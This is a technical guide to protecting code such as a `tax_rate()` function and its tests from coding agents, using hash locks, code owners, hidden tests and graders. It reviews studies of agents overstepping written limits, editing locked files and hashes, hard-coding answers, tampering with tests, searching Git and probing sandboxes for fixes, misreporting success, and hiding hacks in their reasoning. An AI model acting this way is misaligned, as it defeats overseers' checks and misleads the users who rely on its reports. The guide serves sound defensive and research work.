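SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns a text of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A billing lead runs it once on the approved version of `tax_rate()` and stores the hash on the server. If an agent then submits a version that returns 20 instead of 0.20, the hash differs, the status check fails and GitHub blocks the merge. If the agent fixes `src/invoice.py` and edits another function in `src/rates.py`, the hash stays the same and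 the check passes.

The text should include any decorators, which are lines above a Python function that can change what it does. It should also include the marker comment if that needs protecting.

If the check looks the function up by name, the function can move within the file without causing a mismatch. Line numbers would fail as soon as someone added a line above the function. Start and end comments would also work, in any language, but the server needs its own list of the regions it expects, because a program that checks only the regions it finds will pass a file whose markers are missing.

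Whitespace is harder to get right. Windows and Linux end lines differently, so without the normalising step the check could reject a function that nobody meant to change. But deleting all spaces before hashing would hide changes to indentation, which in Python determines which lines belong to an `if` statement. Moving a line out of the `if` can change the result without changing any other character, and the check would miss it.

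Comparing syntax trees avoids most false alarms about layout. A syntax tree is the structure that a language's parser builds from the source code, and Python's leaves out comments and most spacing. The two methods give different results for some changes:

| Submitted change | Comparing the text | Comparing syntax trees |
|---|---|---|
| `0.20` becomes `20` | Reject | Reject |
| `0.20` becomes `0.2` | Reject | Accept |
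| A comment inside the function disappears | Reject | Accept |
| The function moves further down the file | Accept | Accept |
| The function moves to another file | Reject | Reject |
| `src/invoice.py` stops calling the function | Accept | Accept |

For a two-line function, comparing the text is enough. A false alarm takes up a minute of a billing lead's time, and keeping the comments is useful because they explain the limit. Comparing syntax trees makes more sense for long regions in projects that run a formatter often. It requires a parser for each language, and the printed form of a tree can change between Python versions, so it is safer to parse the old and new code at the same time than to store a tree's hash for years.

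The last row of the table applies to any region check. Such a check protects only the function's text, but the invoices also depend on the code that uses the function. If `tax_rate()` returned a constant defined elsewhere in the file, a change to that constant would also pass the check.

### Where to keep the reference value

A hash check compares a file with a stored hash, so it protects nothing if the agent can change both. Docs.rs' *signedsource 0.1.0*, the page for a file-signing library, mentions that the tool can re-sign files. Legitimate generators need this, but it means the signature can't stop anyone who can run the tool. A similar example on Docs.rs stores the hash in the file's header and checks it in a test, so anyone who can edit the file can change the hash too.

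Understanding Data's lock for single functions has the same weakness. It stores the hash in the marker comment directly above the function, so one change can update both, and repeating the check in CI doesn't help much. A hook is supposed to catch the edit earlier, but it hashes the file before the edit is made, so it can't detect the edit that breaks the lock. To change the function deliberately, a developer updates it and then updates the hash in a commit labelled "unlock:". A reviewer would see both updates in the diff, so the lock ultimately relies on the reviewer to catch an unwanted change.

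*Agent ignored RESET and workspace rules despite hash locks and 134 tests* (Kayten, 2026), a user's post on Cursor's forum, describes an agent doing this without permission. Kayten says he used Cursor's agent for more than ten sessions on a bug in a Mac application. The repository had rules files, locked files with stored hashes, and a build step that checked the locks. According to him, the agent edited locked files and updated the hashes to match. It then repeatedly said that it had fixed the bug, with the build and all the tests passing, but the application still failed when he tried it.

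Nobody else has confirmed the account, and the post doesn't include the session logs. But the failure he describes doesn't require unusual circumstances. The agent could write to both the locked files and the hashes, and a failing lock check looks much like any other error that keeps an agent from finishing a task. A reply in the thread advises keeping the lock checks outside the area the agent can edit, where possible.

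A check that runs on a server can use the main branch as its reference. It extracts `tax_rate()` from the main branch and from the submitted change and compares the two, so no one has to maintain a stored hash. The agent can't alter the main branch without getting past the check, provided that the comparison program is also kept outside the submitted branch. When the task is to change the tax rate, a billing lead approves an exception.

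For this repository, moving `tax_rate()` to its own file and importing it from there is simpler, and works with both code owners and mounts. One line in `CODEOWNERS` then protects exactly that function, without a parser or a hash. Region checks are most useful when a file can't be split, for example because a tool requires all its settings in one file.

Moving the function doesn't protect the import, which an agent could still replace with a different rate. A second protected test, with a net amount of 50.00, would catch the mistake an agent is likely to make on this task.

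## Do agents respect limits that are only written down?

A comment takes a minute to write, while mounts, deny rules and region checks take some setting up. If agents nearly always left marked code alone, most projects could rely on comments alone. The choice between written and enforced limits therefore depends partly on how often agents cross a limit when nothing stops them. Studies so far suggest that agents usually keep to written limits, but not often enough to rely on over hundreds of tasks. It is less clear how much of this is because of the written limits themselves.

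### What changes when the prompt states the limit

The cleanest comparison comes from Qu and colleagues, who wrote 76 scenarios, each with a harmless task and something nearby that the agent should leave alone. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code did each task with both prompts, using three models. Its permission prompts were off, so only the text limited what it did. Qu and colleagues judged whether it had overstepped by applying fixed rules to logs and file snapshots.

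| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

The difference is statistically significant for all three models, but it may not hold for other tasks because the researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand. They describe the result as an upper bound for cases sensitive to this wording. The figures also depend on the random seed. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax runs without the scope statement under another seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%, only two scenarios more than with the statement.

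The main benchmark has 500 scenarios and varies five features at once, including the style of the prompt, the number of distractions and how clearly the text sets the boundary. On this benchmark, the effect of stating the boundary nearly disappears. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no mention of the boundary in the text, 12.2% with a hint in a README and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of scope. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. Neither trend is statistically significant.

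With about 167 scenarios at each level, these results are imprecise. For GLM-4.6, a rough 95% interval for the benefit of an explicit statement runs from 5 points worse to 10 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a 17-point drop across all kinds of task. A plausible reason for the gap is that a statement of scope helps only if the agent would otherwise misjudge what the user wants, and the hand-picked set probably has more of those cases. The 11.8% is also a problem for written limits, because in those 20 of 169 runs the agent overstepped even though the text had ruled the action out.

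In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) saw a much larger change from one sentence in a rules file, though in very few runs. In five small repositories, the access token for the job had expired or was for the wrong system, and a more powerful token was in a file the task didn't need. The sentence told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task. OpenCode, a coding agent that Dhuri ran with a DeepSeek model, used the powerful token in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with a neutral file of similar length. With the rule, it tried the token in one run, but a filter blocked the request before it reached the service. The fairest comparison counts that attempt, giving five runs with no file, four with the neutral file and one with the rule. Claude Code and Codex didn't use the token under any of the conditions, so there was nothing for the rule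 to improve.

Dhuri had planned a broader test in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each faced four boundaries: a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted by a third party and a recommendation to install an invented package. He meant to run the first three with the filter on and with it off, to see how often agents crossed each boundary with and without the rules file. Because of an error in his script, the filter was on at those three boundaries in every run, with or without the rules file. He could still count attempts. Agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the filter blocked them all.

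The difference between three attempts and two is almost no evidence about the effect of the file. The boundaries also covered network requests and a package rather than protected source files, so the study applies to `tax_rate()` only indirectly. The low number of attempts is more informative. Claude Code and Codex, running newer models than the ones Qu and colleagues tested, made none in 60 runs, although the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

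### What agents do when nobody mentions a limit

A user who hasn't thought of a limit can't write it down, so it also matters how agents behave when the text is silent.

In one of the scenarios from Qu and colleagues, the user asked Claude Code to fix a failing test of an administration page. The test failed with the message "unauthorized". Claude Code rewrote the function that checks permissions so that it let everyone through, left a comment where the check should have been, and reported that it had fixed the root cause. The invoice task has the same shape: a short shared function stands between the agent and a passing test, and the quickest way forward is to change that function. (According to Claude Code, the original function refused everybody, so a good fix might have had to change it too, though not by removing the check.)

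How often agents overstep depends heavily on the harness. Across the 500 scenarios, OpenHands, an open-source agent, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. With the same three models, the range for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI was 5.4% to 27.7%. The researchers say OpenHands overstepped less because it tends to stop and ask before continuing.

Then the same researchers built *SNARE*, and OpenHands went from best to worst. These are the rates for Sonnet 4.6, the only model version that both benchmarks ran in all four agents:

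| Agent | Qu and colleagues | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Several differences in method could push the newer rates up. *SNARE* devotes more of its runs to the kinds of scenario that have already caused an agent to overstep, and it adds small nudges to the prompt or the files. It also counts any file the agent adds or deletes unasked, even if the user would have been happy with the change. If OpenHands tends to leave extra files behind, that rule alone could explain much of its increase. Claude Code's rate went down, which may be related to how the two studies set up the smaller models that agents call for side tasks.

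Neither column is a sound basis for choosing an agent. In both studies, the harness matters more than the model. In *SNARE*, the harness accounts for 56% of the variation in rates, the model for 21% and the pairing of the two for the rest. A limit that exists only as text may therefore work in one agent and fail in another running the same model.

The overall rate of 19.51% in *SNARE* combines five kinds of scenario: permission is given explicitly, given implicitly, refused explicitly, refused implicitly, or not mentioned. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents break written limits.

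The scoring also has errors. When people rechecked 50 runs from the earlier benchmark, they agreed with the fixed rules on all 25 cleared runs but judged 6 of the 25 flagged runs to be false alarms. Qu and colleagues trace these false alarms to one category, which covers files that change between a check and their use. That category accounted for about 18% of Claude Code's flagged runs in the repetition they break down by category. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

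Agents do show restraint without a rule when something else makes the boundary obvious. In Dhuri's runs where a service refused the agent's request, agents stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs without a rules file, all 15 with the rules file, and 14 of 15 with the neutral one. A refusal is hard to misread, whereas `tax_rate()` without a comment looks like any other function.

### Warnings inside the project

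An agent comes across a marker comment in the project while doing something else. Two results involve warnings of that kind.

In a clean-up task from Qu and colleagues, the project had a `legacy/` directory containing a README marked "do not delete" and a database file the owner had to keep for compliance. The scenario also stated explicitly what was out of scope. OpenHands, running GLM-4.6, deleted the whole directory and described it as temporary leftovers. The published excerpt doesn't show whether the agent had opened the README, and deleting a directory doesn't require opening anything in it. If it hadn't, the warning failed because the agent never saw it, which is also why a marker comment fails against a formatter run over all of `src/`.

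The other result is more favourable. In the runs where a service refused the agent's request, the documentation described an older route that would have finished the job, but marked it "do not use". Dhuri found that only 2 of 45 runs (4.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%) sent a request to that route, both by OpenCode. Every run included the warning, so the result doesn't show how many agents would have taken the older route without it.

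An agent can also know a rule and try the forbidden action anyway. In one run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to an administrative route that deletes data, and the filter blocked them all. Its final message cited the rule in `AGENTS.md` that a second person must confirm destructive calls.

In other cases, the agent never reads the limit. Dhuri cites a study in which agents opened a repository's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nothing reminded them to. That count excludes `AGENTS.md`, which harnesses load automatically. An agent is more likely to see a comment directly above `tax_rate()` than a separate policy document.

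### Following the text too closely

Most worries about written limits assume that the agent will ignore them. The largest effect in Dhuri's study went the other way.

Apart from the boundary tests, Dhuri gave four agents small programming tasks, with and without the rules file, and scored the results using tests the agents couldn't see. The scores for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, while Codex's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

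A single line in the file caused the failures. It required any request handler that can be retried, such as one for payments, to demand a key from the caller so that a repeated request wouldn't charge someone twice. The file also limited agents to implementing exactly what the task asked and required them to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex followed that last instruction and required the key on routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

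Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice, since each agent read it in its own way. That seems right, but Codex obeyed one line of the file more broadly than he had intended, so "advice" may wrongly suggest that it disregarded the file. He accepts that its reading was defensible, and the hidden tests reflect his own reading. Xu and Wu saw something similar when agents followed outdated rules files even though the code contradicted them. An agent that reads a marker comment this strictly might refuse to edit anything in `src/rates.py`, including functions the comment doesn't cover. That does less harm than a wrong tax rate, but the task still fails.

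The user may not notice, either. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete when its code passed the tests it had written itself but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

The drop comes from 6 of 12 repositories, each of which Codex worked through only once, with one rules file. With the neutral file, Codex scored 100%, so clearer wording might have avoided the problem entirely. Dhuri answers that a team writes the file once and many agents read it, so some team will always be relying on wording that one agent interprets differently.

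### Rules files in real projects

Voria and colleagues studied agents' work in GitHub repositories rather than on artificial benchmark tasks. They compared each of 6,541 commits made by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories with the rules file in force at the time.

Nobody could check that many commits by hand, so they automated the work.

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the rules files. It judged 6,552 of them to be explicit, concrete and checkable from the files in a commit.
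2. For each of those, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it.
3. The researchers kept a script if it judged at least two of the ten pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions with a usable script.
4. They ran each script on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file.

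The study found that agents comply with instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed.

This is the best evidence here about ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence about limits than about instructions in general. The scripts tend to check for a violation and report compliance if they don't find one. A commit that had no reason to touch `tax_rate()` would count as obeying a rule to leave it alone, as long as the commit changed some Python file. A prohibition could therefore score close to 100% even if no agent had a reason to break it. The scripts also check only commits, so they would miss a forbidden edit that an agent made and the developer undid before committing.

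The automated steps add their own errors. A person checked a sample of the extracted instructions and found that the model had correctly judged whether an instruction was checkable 85.0% of the time. It usually erred by counting uncheckable instructions as checkable. Two correct pairs out of ten is also a low standard for a script.

Part of the sharp split probably comes from small samples. Half of the instructions the researchers evaluated had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, which forces a score of 0% or 100%. If an agent followed every instruction 70% of the time, its chance of scoring 0% or 100% over three independent commits would be $0.7^3 + 0.3^3$, or 37%. Voria and colleagues also repeat their analysis with only the instructions that had at least five commits, but with five, the same agent would still score 0% or 100% about 17% of the time.

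In ContextCov, a controlled study cited by Dhuri, agents complied with 67.0% of the rules when these were only in the prompt, and with 88.3% when software turned the same rules into checks. The study covered many kinds of rules, and a rule to leave code alone may be easier to follow than most. Still, no one has measured agents following a rules file close to every time.

### Small rates over many tasks

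A low risk per task adds up over many tasks. For 500 independent tasks, the formula from the earlier 200-task example gives about a 63% chance of at least one forbidden edit if the risk is 0.2% per task ($1 - 0.998^{500}$), and about a 99% chance if it is 1%. A team whose agents do 20 tasks a day would reach 500 in five working weeks.

The lowest violation rate in Qu and colleagues' 500-scenario benchmark is 0.2%, from OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7, which had one violation in 485 runs. The paper's 95% interval for that rate is 0.04% to 1.13%. Over 500 tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be 18% at the low end and more than 99% at the high end, so the experiment can't distinguish a small risk from a near certainty. Claude Code had no violations in 76 runs when the scope was stated, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. An agent would need about 1,500 runs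 in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.2%.

These rates don't measure how often agents break written limits in real work, because every benchmark task includes a temptation and most real tasks don't. Temptation also varies a lot from task to task. Of the 953 scenarios that *SNARE* tried on at least three pairings of agent and model, 26 led to violations by at least 80% of the pairings tested, while 291 led to none.

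This matters because the formula assumes that every task carries the same risk. Suppose ten projects have an average rate of 0.2%, but all of the risk is in one project, where the rate is 2%. After 500 tasks each, that project will almost certainly have had a forbidden edit, probably about ten of them, and the other nine will have had none. The formula would predict forbidden edits in about six of the ten projects instead of one. For the owner of `src/rates.py`, the average over all coding tasks is therefore less useful than how often a task gives the agent a reason to change `tax_rate()`, as the failing invoice test does.

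### An experiment on marker comments

None of these results isolates the effect of a marker comment. *SNARE* has many of the parts for such a test, with at least 30 phrasings of each kind of permission or refusal, placed in at least six kinds of location, including code comments. But its headline rates combine results from all those locations, and its method of steering runs toward trouble would distort a comparison between them. A fair test would give every version of the text the same tasks and the same number of runs.

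The billing repository could serve as one of the test projects. The experiment would assign each run at random to one of these versions:

- no comment above `tax_rate()`;
- a comment of the same length that describes the function without restricting it;
- "DO NOT TOUCH" and nothing else;
- the better comment, with its reason, its exception and its alternative;
- the same text in the rules file instead of the code;
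- the better comment together with a line in the rules file saying that agents must respect it.

Comparing the restrictive comments with the descriptive one would show whether the prohibition does anything beyond drawing attention to the function. Moving the same text between the code and the rules file would test Xu and Wu's explanation that models give more weight to rules files than to what they read in code.

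The tasks would need to vary too. In some, editing the protected function should be a tempting but wrong fix, as it is in the invoice task. In others, the agent should have no reason to edit it. In a few, the agent should be asked to change the tax rate, because an agent that refuses has read the comment too strictly, as Codex did with Dhuri's rules file.

Scoring would be simpler than in the studies above. A program can compare the function before and after each run, and hidden tests can check whether the invoices are right. The harness's log should record whether the comment reached the model, to separate agents that ignored it from agents that never saw it. The log should also record edits the agent made and then reversed. No deny rule or sandbox should cover the function, or the experiment would repeat the error in Dhuri's script.

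The rarer the forbidden edits are, the more runs the experiment needs. It would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 5%, and nearly 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.2%. Many different tasks would be better than many repeats of a few, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Dhuri reports an average cost of about 78 cents for a three-step task with Claude Code. At that price, 1,500 runs would cost less than $1,200 for each version.

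A team could use the smaller experiment to decide whether marker comments are worth writing, but it would need the larger one to show that a comment alone is good enough for code like `tax_rate()`.

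## When the protected files decide the agent's score

Editing most protected files doesn't help an agent finish its task. Changing Git's settings, for example, won't correct an invoice. But an agent that changes a test's expected total from 120.00 to 100.20 can pass the test without finding the invoice bug. The harder the bug is, the more the agent gains by editing `tests/` despite the restriction.

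An agent's grader is the tests or program that decide whether its work counts as correct. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good result from the grader without doing the intended task. Changing the tests is one form of reward hacking, and write protection can't stop the others.

### Changing the tests or fitting the code to them

Test tampering means changing the grader. An agent might weaken a test, delete it, mark it to be skipped or change the settings that determine which tests run. Hard-coding leaves the grader alone. The agent writes code that returns the expected answers without working them out, as this function does:

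```python
def invoice_total(net):
    return 120.00
```

The function passes the invoice test and is in `src/invoice.py`, the one file the agent may edit, so a read-only mount, a deny rule and a code owner for `tests/` would not block it. A version that returns `net * 1.20` is harder to spot. It gives the right total for every amount until somebody changes the tax rate, because it never calls `tax_rate()`.

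Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the task is to raise the tax rate from 20% to 25%, the expected total has to change to 125.00. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model from Microsoft Research, judges an edit by whether a correct solution would pass the edited test. In one of its examples, the correct fix to a mathematics library removed an error message, so an agent was right to rewrite the test that expected the error. By the same standard, changing the total to 125.00 is right when the task is to raise the rate and wrong when the task is to fix the bug. A rule about paths can't distinguish these edits, because both change the same line of the same file.

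### How often agents tamper when they can

To measure this, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a directory containing the problem, a file for the solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

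Nine of the problems turned out to have flawed tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem. The results for the three commercial agents differ sharply between these nine and the other 145:

| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, sound tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified a test file, sound tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
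| Deleted a test file, sound tests | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Wrote a partial solution that exploits patterns, sound tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, flawed tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Modified a test file, flawed tests | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Tampering was rare even though nothing prevented it. Gemini CLI modified the test script once, and its solution was correct anyway. It deleted test files only after its code had passed, probably to tidy up. Hard-coding was more common, especially where an honest solution couldn't pass. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but read-only tests wouldn't have prevented any of the cheating here, because the agents that cheated did it in their own code.

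These models date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also ran newer models in the same harness and found no clear trend over time, except that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. They warn that the hacking may have moved to problems harder than those in their set.

*ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in October 2025, consists of deliberately impossible tasks. According to Gabor and colleagues, its test cases are altered to be incorrect or self-contradictory, so an agent can pass all of a task's tests only by cheating. The prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, but they modified them far more often than in *EvilGenie*, which suggests that agents are most likely to ignore such an instruction when a test is visibly wrong. In many cases the agent replaced a wrong expected value with the right one, which a user might well want.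 If the tests are read-only, the agent can't make that repair. It can report the problem, give up or hard-code the wrong answer, and only reporting the problem helps the user.

### The agent that added a test file

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed a coding model's attempts at training tasks based on real changes from GitHub. An automated reviewer labelled behaviour that could earn a pass without an honest fix:

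| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts with it that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing test settings or the test environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Across all attempts, 60.0% passed. Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, but agents may tamper when they are already stuck, so this doesn't show that tampering hurt their chances. Attempts that involved retrieving the answer passed more often, and write-protecting the tests doesn't prevent retrieval.

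One published case involves Django, a popular library for building websites. The agent recalled an instruction about leaving the tests alone, then created a new file in the project's test directory to reproduce the bug. The Qwen Team counts this as test tampering because the file could affect grading if it stayed there.

This case is mild, because the agent changed no existing test and the instruction, as the agent quoted it, said it "DON'T have to modify" the tests, which sounds more like reassurance than a ban. But it shows how an agent can follow the wording of a limit and still write in the area the limit was meant to protect. Making `tests/` read-only would have blocked the new file, and the agent could have put it in a temporary directory instead.

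### Searching for the answer in a locked environment

An agent that can't change anything may still look for a shortcut. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read the code but not edit it. They had no network access, and Gui had removed later versions of each project from the Git history. Because the agents couldn't tamper with tests, the experiment measured their attempts to find the official fix instead of working one out.

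Nearly every model made such attempts. Some looked for later versions of the code in Git, some went through Git's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the disk or probed the sandbox's boundaries. Models made attempts on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to do so on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, did nothing suspicious. It did look up installed packages in one task, but that task was to repair a broken build.

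The count may be too high because it includes listing the system's source code and library directories, which a developer fixing a driver might do for honest reasons. The individual logs are clearer evidence. In one, a model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched several places, found nothing and returned to the task. In another, a model tried to download the current version of the file, failed and then worked out a fix from the code.

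Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak the answer. That would explain why the searches look so similar across models, but the study involved no model training, so it can't rule out other explanations. The habit could also come from the large amount of text about Git and debugging that models learn from, since searching for an existing fix is often good practice.

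### Four defences for the invoice test

Each of these defences deals with a different part of the problem:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | If the expected total has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent not to edit `tests/` | Some edits | Every kind of cheating remains possible | The request can include an exception |
| Make `tests/` read-only | Edits to the test file | Hard-coding, a wrong `tax_rate()`, test settings stored elsewhere | Somebody has to unlock the file or make the edit |
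| Restore the original tests before grading | Any gain from editing those tests | Hard-coding, a wrong `tax_rate()`, changes to files that the grader doesn't restore | The grader discards a correct update, so correct work can fail |
| Keep the deciding tests out of the agent's reach | Edits to those tests, and copying their answers | Errors that the hidden tests don't cover | Somebody has to update the hidden tests too |

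**Asking.** A request takes one sentence and can include what to do if a test looks wrong, such as stopping to report it. That gives the agent an honest way to finish, which the other three defences don't offer by themselves. Gui cites audits in which agents used forbidden shortcuts less when the prompt named them. But the agent can still edit the protected files, and a failing test gives it a reason to do so.

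If the tests are read-only, an agent that tries to edit one finds out at once that it can't, and the tests keep giving it accurate results while it works. Restoring the original tests before grading also protects the score, but an agent that has edited a test will see it pass and stop, and the grader will later reject its work. The test program's settings need the same protection, and they are often in the project's top directory rather than in `tests/`.

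The grader for FrogNano restores the original versions of the test files it uses before running them. A filter flagged 21.3% of the model's attempts on a set of real bug reports as suspicious, and a panel of language models confirmed 2.5% as attempted hacks. The most common attempted hack was weakening a test that the grader would replace, which had no effect on the score.

This protection covers only the files that the grader replaces. Kim and colleagues warn that if an agent weakens a test file outside that set, the edit survives and can change the result. They report that their setup blocked every attempted hack, but in an appendix they describe one attempt, from the fifth round of training, as an effective hack. The containers had network access, and in that case the agent seems to have obtained the published fix, which overwriting tests can't prevent.

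Suppose the agent can't see the second test suggested earlier, which uses a net amount of 50.00. The test catches both the function that always returns 120.00 and a `tax_rate()` that returns 20. The version that returns `net * 1.20` still passes unless the test also changes the tax rate.

In *EvilGenie*, no hard-coded solution to a problem with sound tests passed the held-out cases, but three of Claude Code's partial solutions did. The held-out cases also rejected a few honest solutions that were too slow or failed on an unusual input. A language model that read the finished code was a better detector. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as Gabor and colleagues could tell, missed none that it should have flagged. Contest solutions are short, though, and the researchers expect detection to be harder in large codebases.

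Hidden tests also cause problems for honest agents. An agent can't use them to find its mistakes, and they may check for something the task description doesn't mention. The Qwen Team found a task whose hidden test passed only if a message contained a particular spelling mistake. It therefore makes sense to let the agent run some tests and hold back others.

### The grader still has to run the agent's code

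Even a hidden test has to run the code it checks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built a grader that added its test file only after the agent had submitted its work, so the agent had no chance to edit the file. But the grader then ran the tests and the agent's code in the same program, which let the code interfere with how the program determined or reported the test results.

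For comparison, they wrote a strict grader that runs the code in a separate process and compares the returned values itself. They count a submission $s$ as a hack if

$$D(s) \neq \emptyset \ \wedge \ E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1 \ \wedge \ E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of known tricks found in the code. In words, the submission contains a trick, passes the weak grader and fails the strict one. The last two conditions matter because a trick may sit unused in code that solves the task. For the billing repository, the equivalent of the strict grader would be a server job that runs the invoice code in its own process, passes it some amounts and checks the totals from outside.

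The benchmark *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) has a second agent grade the first agent's work instead of using test results as the score. Experienced engineers wrote its 60 tasks, each with a list of criteria that the first agent never sees. After the first agent finishes, the system copies the criteria into the container, and the grading agent reads the log, inspects the changes and runs the code. In 44 tasks, it also receives the output of tests or other automatic checks as evidence. If the first agent has rewritten the tests, the grading agent can see that in the list of changes. The grading agent also ignores any rules files left in the workspace, which might otherwise influence its verdict.

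This arrangement handles legitimate updates better than the four defences, because the first agent may edit a test and the grading agent can judge whether the edit was right. The drawback is that a language model now decides the score and can be wrong. In a check on 293 verdicts, three candidate models each agreed with an engineer 85% or 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did. Heiner and colleagues use a model that was not one of those three. They also record signs of tampering in every attempt but don't publish how often these occur, so the benchmark is a good example of the design but doesn't show how much tampering it prevents.

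A team with one billing repository needs only part of this. It can let the agent read and run `tests/test_invoice.py` but not change it. The server can run the main branch's copy of that file, along with a hidden test that uses a different amount and tax rate. When a test has to change, the agent can propose the edit in its report, and a billing lead can make it.

### Why tampering matters more in training

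If an agent changes a test while working for a user, the damage is one bad change, which a reviewer may still catch. During training, the same act can become a habit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the model passes by tampering with the tests, training reinforces the tampering just as it would reinforce a correct solution.

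The arithmetic makes this worse on hard tasks. FrogNano's training runs eight attempts at each task and compares each reward $R_j$ with the others:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive $A_j$ makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a larger value does so more strongly. Suppose seven attempts at the invoice bug fail honestly and the eighth passes by changing the expected total. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so $A_j$ is about 2.6 for the tampering attempt and −0.4 for each honest failure. If four of the eight attempts had passed honestly, each pass would have got only 1. On a task that the model can't yet solve, tampering may be the only behaviour that training rewards.

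FrogNano's grader overwrites the edited tests, so a tampering attempt fails like the others and training doesn't reward it. From the end of the first training round to the end of the fifth, the model's score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed hacking attempts stayed at or below 3.0%. Kim and colleagues didn't train a second model without the protection, so the steady hacking rate is consistent with the protection having worked but doesn't prove it.

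The Qwen Team did make a comparison of this kind, using a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and lowers the reward when it finds a shortcut. The monitor mainly looks for agents retrieving the answer, so the result concerns reward hacking more broadly than test tampering. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
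| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor has a pass rate almost eight points higher, but by the monitor's count it solves far fewer tasks honestly. That count may flatter the other model, which was trained with the same monitor and may partly have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The team tries to prevent this by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

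In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* raised the wider concern that a model that learns to cheat its graders may also start to misbehave in other ways. According to Hu and colleagues, the study showed that training can elicit hacks based on what a model already knows about software testing. It also found misaligned reasoning alongside final answers that looked safe.

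Hu and colleagues followed the same approach with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They told the models about weaknesses in the grader, either in the prompt or through earlier training on invented documents, and then trained them on hard contest problems with the weak grader. All four learned to hack, even when the prompt prohibited it, though they then started later and did it less. In the runs that used invented documents, the models' reasoning left out the hacks or presented them as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two models and nearly all cases for the other two, so reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable way to detect tampering.

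The study supports the first part of Anthropic's argument, that training on a weak grader teaches hacking. It doesn't settle the second part, because it measured only hacks in code, not other kinds of misbehaviour. The conditions also favoured hacking, since the models had information about the grader's weaknesses and could rarely solve the problems without hacking.

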